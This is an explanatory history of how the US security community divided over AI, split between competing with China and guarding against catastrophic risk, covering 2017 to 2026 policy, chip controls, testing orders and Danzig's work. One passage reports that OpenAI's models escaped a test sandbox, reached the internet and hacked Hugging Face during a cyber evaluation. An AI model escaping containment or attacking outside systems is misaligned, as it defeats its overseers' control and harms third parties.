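# China competition and catastrophic risk: how the US security community has divided over AI, 2017–2026

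## The two camps and what they disagree about

The US security community has argued since 2017 over how to treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some officials mainly see a contest with China, in which the country with stronger systems gains a military and economic advantage. Others stress that AI could help people cause mass harm or could escape human control. Many leading figures share both concerns but disagree over which comes first when the two conflict. In June 2026, for example, the White House had to decide whether to delay a powerful American model for safety tests and give Chinese developers time to catch up.

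That month officials asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to postpone the broad release of its new model, GPT-5.6. A similar directive had already forced OpenAI's rival Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of fear that they would help hackers. David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's AI adviser, publicly objected. He wrote that Trump had declared a race a year earlier and had chosen to win it through innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". As Axios noted in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), American labs could now be slowed by restrictions that Chinese labs do not face. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argued in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) that the government needs to be able to test models itself because companies have economic reasons to promote what their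 models can do.

How much a delay matters depends on how many months the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A draft executive order of May 2026 allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model before wider release. The order Trump signed in June allows up to 30, and some in industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial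 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. Ninety days is more than a third of an eight-month lead and three quarters of a four-month lead, while 30 days is an eighth or a quarter. These fractions probably overstate how much of the lead would be lost, since a company can keep training and using a model internally while the government tests it. The loss of sales and users is more certain.

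A delay also achieves little if hackers can download an equally capable Chinese model. There is conflicting evidence on whether they can. In June, Axios cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 in front-end coding tests, as Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on joint testing by the British institute and CAISI, found the model's hacking skills well below those of the newest frontier models.

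### Who holds which powers

The security community consists of the White House security staff, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the security parts of other departments, and the think tanks and former officials around them. No single body in it runs AI policy.

| Body | What it can do about AI |
|---|---|
| National Security Council (NSC) | Coordinates the departments for the president through a staff under the national security adviser; commands no agency |
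| Pentagon (Department of War) | Buys and uses military AI, defends its own networks, houses the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Intelligence agencies | The NSA director decides which models are powerful enough for government testing; the director of national intelligence leads the AI task force of October 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Runs export controls, the rules that forbid or license sales abroad; tests models through CAISI |
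| Treasury Department | Leads a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies find and patch software flaws |
| National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House and advises on which models need testing |
| Department of Homeland Security | Issues binding cyber-defence directives to civilian agencies through its cybersecurity agency, CISA |

Much of this division of labour dates from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA design a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities, which the NSA director uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other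 trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order authorises no mandatory licence.

Within two weeks of the signing, compulsion came instead from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who imposed export controls on Anthropic. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) described the controls as in effect a licensing regime that could reach other labs. Export controls are the government's main tool against China's AI industry, and Lutnick had used them to hold back an American model.

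The order also shows that the NSC and CAISI had lost influence. The national security adviser has a consulting role in the section on civilian networks and none in the section on testing models, and Axios' June list of the people running AI policy included nobody from the NSC. The order does not mention CAISI, though a month earlier the center had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were meanwhile arguing over their roles. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was too slow. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*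 (2026) lists Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, among its members. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Bessent and Vice President JD Vance.

### What each camp asks first

Officials and advisers in the China-competition camp judge an AI policy first by whether it keeps the United States ahead of China, while those in the catastrophic-risk camp judge it first by whether it prevents mass-casualty misuse or loss of control. The Trump administration is itself divided. In May 2026 Trump postponed a draft order on voluntary testing, telling reporters that America was leading China and that the order might "get in the way of that lead", as Axios reported in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Two weeks earlier Kevin Hassett, who directs Trump's National Economic Council, had called for every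 lab to put new models through a safety review like the one for new drugs, according to The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026).

The camps have names for each other. "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who fears disaster from AI, and a source told Axios that the May order was "just something doomers wanted". "Hawk", for someone who favours confronting China, can be critical or neutral, depending on the speaker.

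Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm, especially with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In 2025 several companies added stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. No such case has occurred, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that resembles the beginning of one. During a test of hacking skills, its models escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face,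 an online library of AI models, to look for help with the test (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face fought off the attack with some effort, so people did regain control.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a full loss of control is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that the published evidence makes such scenarios only weakly plausible, but recommends that governments keep monitoring the AI abilities that would make them possible.

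Misuse fits the habits of security agencies better than loss of control does, because it involves a human enemy whom they can identify and deter. American testing reflects that preference. CAISI concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, while the mandate of South Korea's institute includes loss of control. The benchmark in the June order covers only hacking. An official can support all of this testing without accepting that an AI system might itself become the adversary.

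### Where they agree and where they part

The two camps have agreed most firmly on chip controls, starting with the 2022 rules, which both supported. Training frontier AI takes very large numbers of advanced chips, so limits on sales slow Chinese developers, whatever an official's reason for wanting that. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden NSC official then at Anthropic, told the Senate in 2025 that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules, and that their lead in computing power rests on chips. People who fear AI itself have a further reason to support the controls. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that every month of lead also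 matters for safety, because rivals in a tight race would abandon caution.

The exceptions on chips come mostly from people who also want to beat China. At a conference in September 2025, Sriram Krishnan, then a White House AI adviser, proposed measuring success by market share, which favours selling American products everywhere, including to China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in effect that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Axios concluded in *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* that people could invoke competition with China to support almost any position.

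Both camps also want to prevent the theft of model weights, the trained parameters that make up a finished model. Stolen weights would give China a finished American model for free, and would give anyone else a copy without the developer's safeguards. There is little dispute about government adoption of AI either. The June order directs agencies to widen access to the strongest models for their own cyber defence and for hospitals, banks and utilities.

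The two camps disagree most openly about pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Opponents say that voluntary tests will become a permit requirement. Industry figures objected more narrowly that the 90-day draft might stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. Supporters reply that a danger found after release is much harder to contain.

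That reply is strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. Jason Hausenloy (2025), an independent AI policy researcher, also argues for keeping American weights closed because China has strong engineers but too few chips, so free American models supply what it lacks. The case for open American weights is that Chinese open-weight models already hold several top places on the usage leaderboard of OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, and closed American models leave that market to them. Defenders also use open weights, and Hugging Face relied on them in fighting off OpenAI's models.

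Senator Ted Cruz puts beating China ahead of safety rules because he thinks the winner's values will dominate AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a slower pace but rejects a halt because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

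The last main dispute is over talks with Beijing. Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls in place, and in September 2026 the Trump administration took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would require little of either country, but a treaty limiting development would require each to trust or inspect the other's data centers, and hard-line officials object to that.

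### Two scales of worry

Worry about China and worry about AI itself are separate, and an official can have a lot or a little of either. The table describes one kind of official for each combination. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary.

| | Less worried about AI itself | More worried about AI itself |
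|---|---|---|
| **More worried about China's AI** | Technology adviser who thinks release delays help Beijing | Security aide who wants chip controls and model testing together |
| **Less worried about China's AI** | Defence planner who doubts AGI is near and would rather buy ships and missiles | Biosecurity specialist who wants dangerous models tested, whoever built them |

Sacks belongs at the top left. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, belongs at the top right. He said on leaving office that the next few years would settle both whether AI "leads to catastrophe" and whether China or America prevails. Amodei, a company executive, holds the same combination of views. The defence planner at the bottom left may worry a great deal about China's navy, and is placed there only for doubting that AI will decide the contest. The bottom right has few prominent names in government,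 and the closest matches outside it are on the populist right. Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson warn about superintelligence, and Hausenloy writes that many on the populist right also dread a new cold war.

People in the top right are the hardest to fit into the two-camp picture, because they can side with either camp. In May 2026 officials described three White House factions, according to TechCentral.ie and The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation*. Sacks wanted light rules, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Michael wanted tight limits on models like Mythos, and Wiles and Bessent were in between. One official called the Hegseth group "AI hawks who are afraid of it". They largely feared that China would get hold of the models, so a China-first argument led them to the restrictions that the catastrophic-risk camp wanted.

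### Two published maps

In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) sorts people by when they expect AGI. Sprinters think it is close and will give whoever gets there first a lasting, perhaps permanent, advantage. They include Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and the security official Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI. Marathoners expect AI to spread unevenly, one industry at a time. Webster, a fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, counts most China specialists among them. Skeptics such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all.

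Each forecast leads to different policies. Sprinters want strict chip embargoes, giant data centers for training, and money for AI even if that means scrapping a new fighter or submarine program. Marathoners care more about using AI widely and cheaply, and about allies and talent, especially India's. Skeptics suspect that chip controls are counterproductive because they hope China will overinvest. In August 2025, Webster recommended the marathoners' approach because AGI looked unlikely in the near term, while staying ready to switch if that changed.

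Beliefs about when AGI will arrive explain disputes that a two-camp picture cannot. Two officials equally afraid of China will fight over budgets if one expects AGI in three years and the other in thirty. But Webster's map barely covers whether AGI would be safe to build. It groups Amodei and Altman with anyone who expects AGI soon and would build it as fast as possible, so it cannot be used to predict how someone in that group will vote on testing.

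Hausenloy identifies three factions around Trump: accelerationists, who oppose regulation; national security hawks; and the populist right. He divides the hawks into two groups. "Accelerate America" hawks want to win by going faster, with proposals ranging from easier permits to a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. "Obstruct China" hawks want to make sure that China loses. Their milder measures are security evaluations, closed weights and export controls. Stronger ones are public thresholds, enforced with sanctions or cyberattacks if China crosses them, and finally a verified deal in which America also restrains itself.

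Hausenloy argues that hawks move from one group to the other when they fear AI itself, because beating Beijing is worthless if the United States then loses control of what it has built. This explains how the same person can want both chip controls and safety tests, which would look like a compromise if there were only two camps. Hegseth and Michael fit the obstruction group a year after Hausenloy described it. Krishnan fits neither group of hawks, because winning by market share includes selling to the rival, a policy Hausenloy would count as accelerationist. Hausenloy openly favours a deal with Beijing, which may be why the map treats mutual restraint as the far end of hawkishness, though many hawks would see it as surrender.

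## 2017 to 2020: rivalry with China becomes policy, and a first warning about losing control

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the defeat China's "Sputnik moment". Two months later China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make major breakthroughs in AI by 2025 and lead the world in it by 2030. President Xi Jinping returned to the subject twice that October. Beijing was also promoting "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies and the armed forces share technology. Brookings' *US-China Relations in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Dean Garfield, the head of an American technology trade group, on the "hysteria" this caused in Washington.

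Those worried about competition from China had evidence to cite. Xi named five companies, among them Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, as national champions. Within a year, investors were putting more money into Chinese AI startups than into American ones, according to The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* By 2018 China was filing two and a half times as many AI patents as the United States, though patent counts are a weak guide to quality and to who had the most capable systems.

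Some of the alarm came from people who wanted government money. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep pace. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". The New Yorker reported the episode, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats it as an early case of tech executives' lasting habit of invoking competition with China. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

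### The strategy documents

The Pentagon's interest in AI was older than the Chinese plan. Robert Work, deputy defense secretary under Obama and Trump from 2014 to July 2017, wanted AI and autonomous weapons to restore an advantage that China and Russia had eroded. He said their purpose was to keep American forces ahead of both countries, and he wanted "our competitors to wonder what's behind the black curtain". The Future of Life Institute (2017), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, quoted both remarks as signs of a coming arms race. Work was thinking about deterrence, since a rival unsure of what American forces can do will hesitate to attack them.

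In April 2017 Work set up Project Maven, a Pentagon team that used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. In the founding memo, he justified the project by the need to stay ahead of increasingly capable adversaries. Google supplied software but decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. The protesters objected to working on weapons at all, a different complaint from those of either camp. Pentagon leaders responded by talking about China, and in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper urged technology companies to work with the military and warned of Beijing's ambitions.

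The National Security Strategy of December 2017 described China and Russia as rivals trying to weaken American power. It gave AI only a few lines, as one of the technologies in which the United States had to lead. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of early 2018 ranked competition between states above terrorism as the country's main security concern and promised broad investment in military AI. It also warned of "an ever more lethal and disruptive battlefield". The Arms Control Association's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020) quotes this line as the first official description of the new environment. From then on, the military saw AI as one of the things that would decide a war with China.

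In February 2019 Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI. It directed agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets and to open government data and computing power to researchers, but provided no new money. The order did not name China, though it called for protecting American AI from strategic competitors. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which now houses CAISI, to plan technical standards for reliable and trustworthy AI. The next day the Pentagon published its own AI strategy, which listed military ethics and AI safety among its priorities. Both documents treated safety as a quality that good systems should have, but neither discussed whether the effort to stay ahead might itself be dangerous.

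As WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* points out, older worries about military modernisation, human rights and fair markets were reason enough for the administration's toughest measures against Chinese technology, whatever officials thought about AI. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying a foreign firm without a licence. A year later it extended the ban to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. The administration also listed SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and worked with the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Officials who cared mainly about AI could later use the same tools.

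### Danzig's argument

The first prominent warning from inside the security community came from Richard Danzig, secretary of the Navy under President Clinton and a consultant to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. *An Irresistible Force Meets a Moveable Object* (Danzig, 2017) described the harm new technology might do to the liberal world order, as one of many possible futures. That October, according to Baker's (2017) summary of the conversation on *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, Danzig asked the Pentagon to think harder about how its own weapons might kill Americans without any enemy action. The full argument appeared in May 2018 in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank that Work had led before joining the Pentagon.

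Danzig accepts that the military should seek technological superiority because it deters attack. But deterrence only influences people who are deciding whether to attack. It "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence", so superiority is not the same as security.

The next premise is that AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems are complex, opaque and new, and that they interact with one another. Danzig expects accidents, in which a machine or its operator fails, and emergent effects, which arise from a whole system and cannot be found by examining its parts. He also expects sabotage, for instance by feeding a learning system false examples until it makes the mistakes an enemy wants. He concludes that on a number of occasions the American security establishment "will lose control of what it creates".

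The third step connects the general worry about accidents to rivalry. When one military invents something, others soon copy it, and some of them care less about safety or have less money for it. More systems then interact, and more of them are badly made. American success therefore raises the risk of accidents however careful American engineers are, because a virus or pathogen that escapes in another country can still reach the United States.

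Danzig adds that nobody can estimate these risks reliably and that no known method will eliminate them or even stop them growing. The Pentagon's standard answer was to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve any use of force. Danzig finds this "of little and declining benefit". Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with Danzig, explains that officers now see the battlefield through sensors and software, and that a person who gets all the facts from the machine cannot independently check it.

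Danzig uses "loss of control" more broadly than most later debates about AI do. For him it includes a laboratory leak, a missile battery that fires on the wrong aircraft, and a system that people cannot shut down. He thought simple error far likelier than a machine turning hostile. That probably made his argument easier for military readers to accept, since they didn't have to believe in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) later extended the idea to superintelligence. It describes a race to build such a system, without agreement that anyone could control it, as an extreme case of "technology roulette".

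### What the precedents support

Danzig bases his argument on nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems. American nuclear weapons were among the most heavily guarded machines ever built, but the Air Force still accidentally dropped two on North Carolina, neither of which detonated. The Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll produced a much larger explosion than its designers had predicted, and its fallout contaminated more than 600 people.

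In the aviation cases, people and automation failed together. On Air France flight 447, a minor sensor fault made the autopilot hand control back to a junior pilot, who pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot missile battery's computer mistook a British jet for an enemy, and the battery's crew did not overrule it in time. The Army ordered the batteries out of automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched back to it, and a US Navy pilot died. Breaking Defense drew these cases from Danzig's work and its own reporting.

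The armed forces came to depend on networked software before anyone had secured it, and *Technology Roulette* treats this as proof that adding control afterwards is extremely expensive and perhaps impossible. Danzig had made this case in an earlier study, "Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit". It argued that cyber systems "grant unprecedented powers" while making their users less secure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*.

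Danzig's example of an emergent effect is the outbreak of the First World War. Railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation had never before worked together on such a scale, and the danger came from their combination rather than from any single railway timetable. Each country feared that the other side would be ready first. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia alone, his generals replied that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos.

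These cases are much better evidence that accidents will happen than that they will be catastrophic. The North Carolina bombs did not explode, and the Patriot failures killed three people. There is also evidence that organisations can limit the risk. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents involving software, notes that the Navy's nuclear carriers and submarines have excellent safety records with complex, interdependent technology. Danzig would presumably reply that carrier crews have had decades to learn a fairly stable technology, whereas military AI will meet some enemy tactics for the first time in battle, and no test could have prepared it for them.

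### The remedies, and a rival that does not hold back

Danzig does not think the accidents can be prevented altogether, so much of the report's advice is about coping with them. Danzig recommends that the Pentagon shift some of its effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for mistakes, and that engineers design systems to fail in limited ways and recover quickly. In the interview, Danzig mentioned built-in off switches, such as the one in Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program and then shut itself down after a set time. Danzig also wanted more use of red teams, groups of outsiders who look for flaws, and warned that secrecy makes the problem worse by keeping them away.

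Danzig's most demanding recommendation is to work with China and Russia on reporting systems, shared controls, contingency plans and treaties. His model is nuclear arms control, which was laborious and imperfect. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while many experts in the 1960s expected dozens.

Within weeks, CyberSecPolitics (2018), a blog on hacking and policy, objected. Its author admired Danzig and agreed with him about the human in the loop and about secrecy. But "we're in a race", the blog replied, and no way out can depend on slowing technology down. It added that controls on military hardware would not catch much, since a drone for taking selfies is almost identical to a military one.

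This reading is a little unfair to Danzig, who accepts the race and never proposes to halt it, but the worry behind it is serious. Careful design and testing take time, and an adversary that skips them may field its weapons first. Danzig answers that Beijing does not want its own systems to fail either, so each side gains when the other is more careful. That works for accidents that hurt the country that causes them, or everyone, but less well where carelessness gives a military advantage. Danzig also concedes that nuclear weapons were easier to control than AI because they cannot copy themselves or alter their own code, which weakens the analogy behind his diplomatic remedy.

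Paul Scharre, then director of the technology program at CNAS, argued in a 2019 article, summarised by CNAS (2019), that falling behind was a smaller danger than the belief in a race, which would push every country to deploy unsafe systems. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) added that the competition did not meet the traditional definition of an arms race, but that perceiving it as one could lead states to cut corners on testing. On this view, officials who warn that China will not hold back make China less likely to do so. But the officials may also be right about China, and no evidence from these years could settle the question.

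### Pandemics, leaks and the people around Danzig

The clearest example of Danzig's advice in practice came from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). The agency pays universities and companies to solve specific problems for the intelligence agencies, according to an interview with its director, Jason Matheny (Eaves 2017). Danzig's report reproduces a checklist that Matheny used before starting a program. It covers how long a major rival, or a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources, would need to turn the technology into a weapon. It also covers whether the United States would regret the invention if someone leaked, stole or copied it, how foreign intelligence services might misread the program, whether defences could come first, and whether designers could make the technology harder to steal or mass-produce.

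The same list is useful to both camps, because a leak can help both a rival state and a terrorist group. But someone concerned only with competition would not ask its central question, which is whether one would regret having invented something. *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk*, from the Institute for Progress, later recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, adopt something similar.

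Before he entered intelligence work, Matheny trained in public health and economics, worked on global health and co-founded New Harvest, which supports new agricultural biotechnology. He then studied existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Cipher Brief (2022), which introduces him as an "apocaloptimist", mentions his 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. He joined IARPA in 2009 and later became its director. As director, he spoke at a 2016 conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time (listing for Matheny, *Government-driven science and technology*).

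Biology shaped how Matheny thought about other technologies. In The Cipher Brief's *Getting the Intelligence Edge with High Risk, High Payoff Research*, an interview from his time as director, he said the country was about five years behind where it needed to be in biosecurity. He described an experiment in which changing one gene made a mousepox virus resistant to existing vaccines, a result nobody had predicted. He said the genome of the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, was free to download, and that a skilled team with a few million dollars could build the virus. He also noted that a pathogen, unlike a hydrogen bomb, can multiply on its own. He wanted to worry equally about "the risks to us and the risks from us".

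Pathogens already posed most of the dangers Danzig feared from AI. Accidents do as much harm as attacks, copies are easy to make, and an escape abroad becomes a problem at home. Danzig had spent years studying biological terrorism, including in a CNAS study of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons before releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. So the catastrophic-risk camp in the security community started with people who already feared self-replicating organisms and then asked whether software might behave similarly.

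Most of the panelists at the report's launch on 4 June 2018 were officials or officers. CNAS's *“Technology Roulette” Report Launch* (2018) lists James Cartwright, a retired Marine general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Valerie Browning, who ran a research office at DARPA. Jeff Alstott, who managed programs under Matheny at IARPA, also took part, and Scharre hosted. Danzig also presented the argument at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, according to the University of Oxford's *Technology Roulette*. The two audiences had little in common except an interest in how powerful technology goes wrong. A foundation was already paying to bring the argument to more people.

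### Why a catastrophic-risk funder paid for China research

That foundation was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs. It funds work on risks from pandemics and AI, as well as global health. In January 2019 it awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years for a new think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with Matheny as its director. The university announced the center that February in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*.

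Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the foundation's reasons for funding the center. It expected that if AI kept improving quickly, governments would make major decisions about it, and the details of those decisions could do great good or great harm. The foundation shared Danzig's view that security officials often cared too much about technological superiority. It thought some of the most important dangers from advanced AI were accidents and emergent effects, including arms races and first strikes by countries afraid of losing their weapons, and that a "single-minded pursuit" of superiority could make these dangers much worse. The foundation believed officials would listen to Matheny because people in defence and intelligence already respected him.

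The interest in China follows from this, though the foundation did not say so explicitly. Security officials were asking about China, so an adviser who could not answer them would have had no influence on anything else. If the danger was a race driven by fear, it also helped to know what China was really doing. William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, had been the main analyst of Chinese science at the CIA's open-source branch. Helen Toner, its director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied China's AI industry while living in Beijing. The rest of the founding team included Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cybersecurity, and Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official who had worked on arms control.

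The foundation also noted that useful advice might not yet be possible, that attention from security officials might bring harmful early regulation, and that the case for the grant depended so heavily on Matheny that it would have to reconsider if he left. He left for the Biden White House in 2021, but the foundation continued to fund CSET. By that August, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, had produced over 120 reports, and expected its funding to pass $100 million by 2025.

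The foundation's money did not obviously make Washington less interested in superiority. In February 2020 Tarun Chhabra, then at CSET, co-wrote a report recommending that the United States and its allies coordinate their terms for exporting leading AI chips to China. In April his colleague Saif Khan co-wrote a paper supporting controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on democracies for the best chips. Transformer counts CSET and its funder among the institutions that later shaped the Biden administration's view of a race with China. Transformer's main funder is the same foundation, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the foundation's part.

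The papers can be reconciled with the grant if a longer lead leaves room for caution, as Aschenbrenner would later argue, because someone who fears AI itself should then want one. Danzig's third premise counts against this argument, since rivals copy what the leader builds and may care less about making it safe. Chip controls might address that problem by making copying harder, but they also give Beijing a reason to hurry. CSET's researchers favored seeking the lead, and Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan brought that idea to the White House when they joined it in 2021.

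## 2021 to 2022: the chip controls that both camps supported

In March 2021, six weeks after Joe Biden became president, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) sent Congress its final report. Congress had created the commission in 2018. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, the founder of Project Maven. Its other members included Matheny and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

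NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China could lead the world in AI within a decade. The commissioners wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, armed forces ready to use AI by 2025, and a lead over China of at least two generations in advanced chips. But they thought the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce", a passage Xu Klein quoted in the South China Morning Post.

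The commissioners mostly saw careful testing as a way to get AI into service. NSCAI's *Chapter 7*, on "justified confidence", argues that officers will not use, and Congress will not fund, systems that fail in unpredictable ways. Traditional testing could not show how an AI system would perform, so the commissioners asked for new methods, standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and ways to monitor systems in use. They also wanted Washington to make biosecurity a top priority, affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, though they shared some of Danzig's worry and accepted that unchecked autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis by accident.

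More than 19 of the commission's proposals became law in the defence act for fiscal 2021, according to ExecutiveGov (2021). Congress passed that act before the commission's final report came out, so those proposals must have come from its earlier reports.

The Biden administration's controls were stricter than the commission's advice on AI chips and looser on the machines that make chips. In NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the commissioners proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse nearly all sales to China of the two most advanced kinds of lithography machine, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. They warned that sweeping controls on chips could badly hurt American chipmakers. For the best AI chips, they asked only that sellers report their sales every quarter and certify that buyers would not use the chips for human rights abuses. In October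 2022 the administration stopped sales of the best chips to China altogether. But it left a gap in its controls on the older of the two kinds of machine, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

### Why computing power looked like the best point of control

Researchers at CSET had worked out most of the reasoning behind the controls before Biden's election. In two 2020 pieces, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* and the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, Buchanan divided modern AI into three inputs: data, algorithms and computing power. Officials focused on the first two, but China had plenty of data and capable researchers. Algorithms also spread easily, and the commission thought export controls on them would probably fail, but chips are physical goods that customs officers can stop.

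The next step was to show that more computing power reliably produces better AI. In 2020 Dario Amodei and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves as developers train it with more computing power. That May OpenAI released GPT-3, a system that could write whole paragraphs in response to a prompt. Buchanan said on ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that these two events convinced him and others on their way into the administration. He admitted that in 2021 they could not have proved it to anyone.

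A country limited to older chips could still train a leading AI system, but at a much higher cost. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies* (2019), Khan noted that training such a system could cost tens of millions of dollars even with specialised chips, and many times more without them.

The last step concerned who makes the chips and the machines that produce them. Three countries held more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML made extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind, which cost over $100 million each. ASML and Nikon of Japan were the only makers of the next best kind, immersion machines. Khan estimated that without lithography machines and other advanced tools, Chinese factories would eventually be limited to chips of the 90-nanometre generation or older. Leading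 AI chips were of the 16-nanometre generation or newer (smaller numbers are more advanced). Khan thought it very likely that China would fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years, because it lacked engineers with practical know-how that can't be learned from blueprints.

Khan also listed the drawbacks. The leading toolmakers earned 15 to 30 percent of their revenue in China. Some might move abroad to escape the rules, as satellite makers had once done, and Beijing could retaliate.

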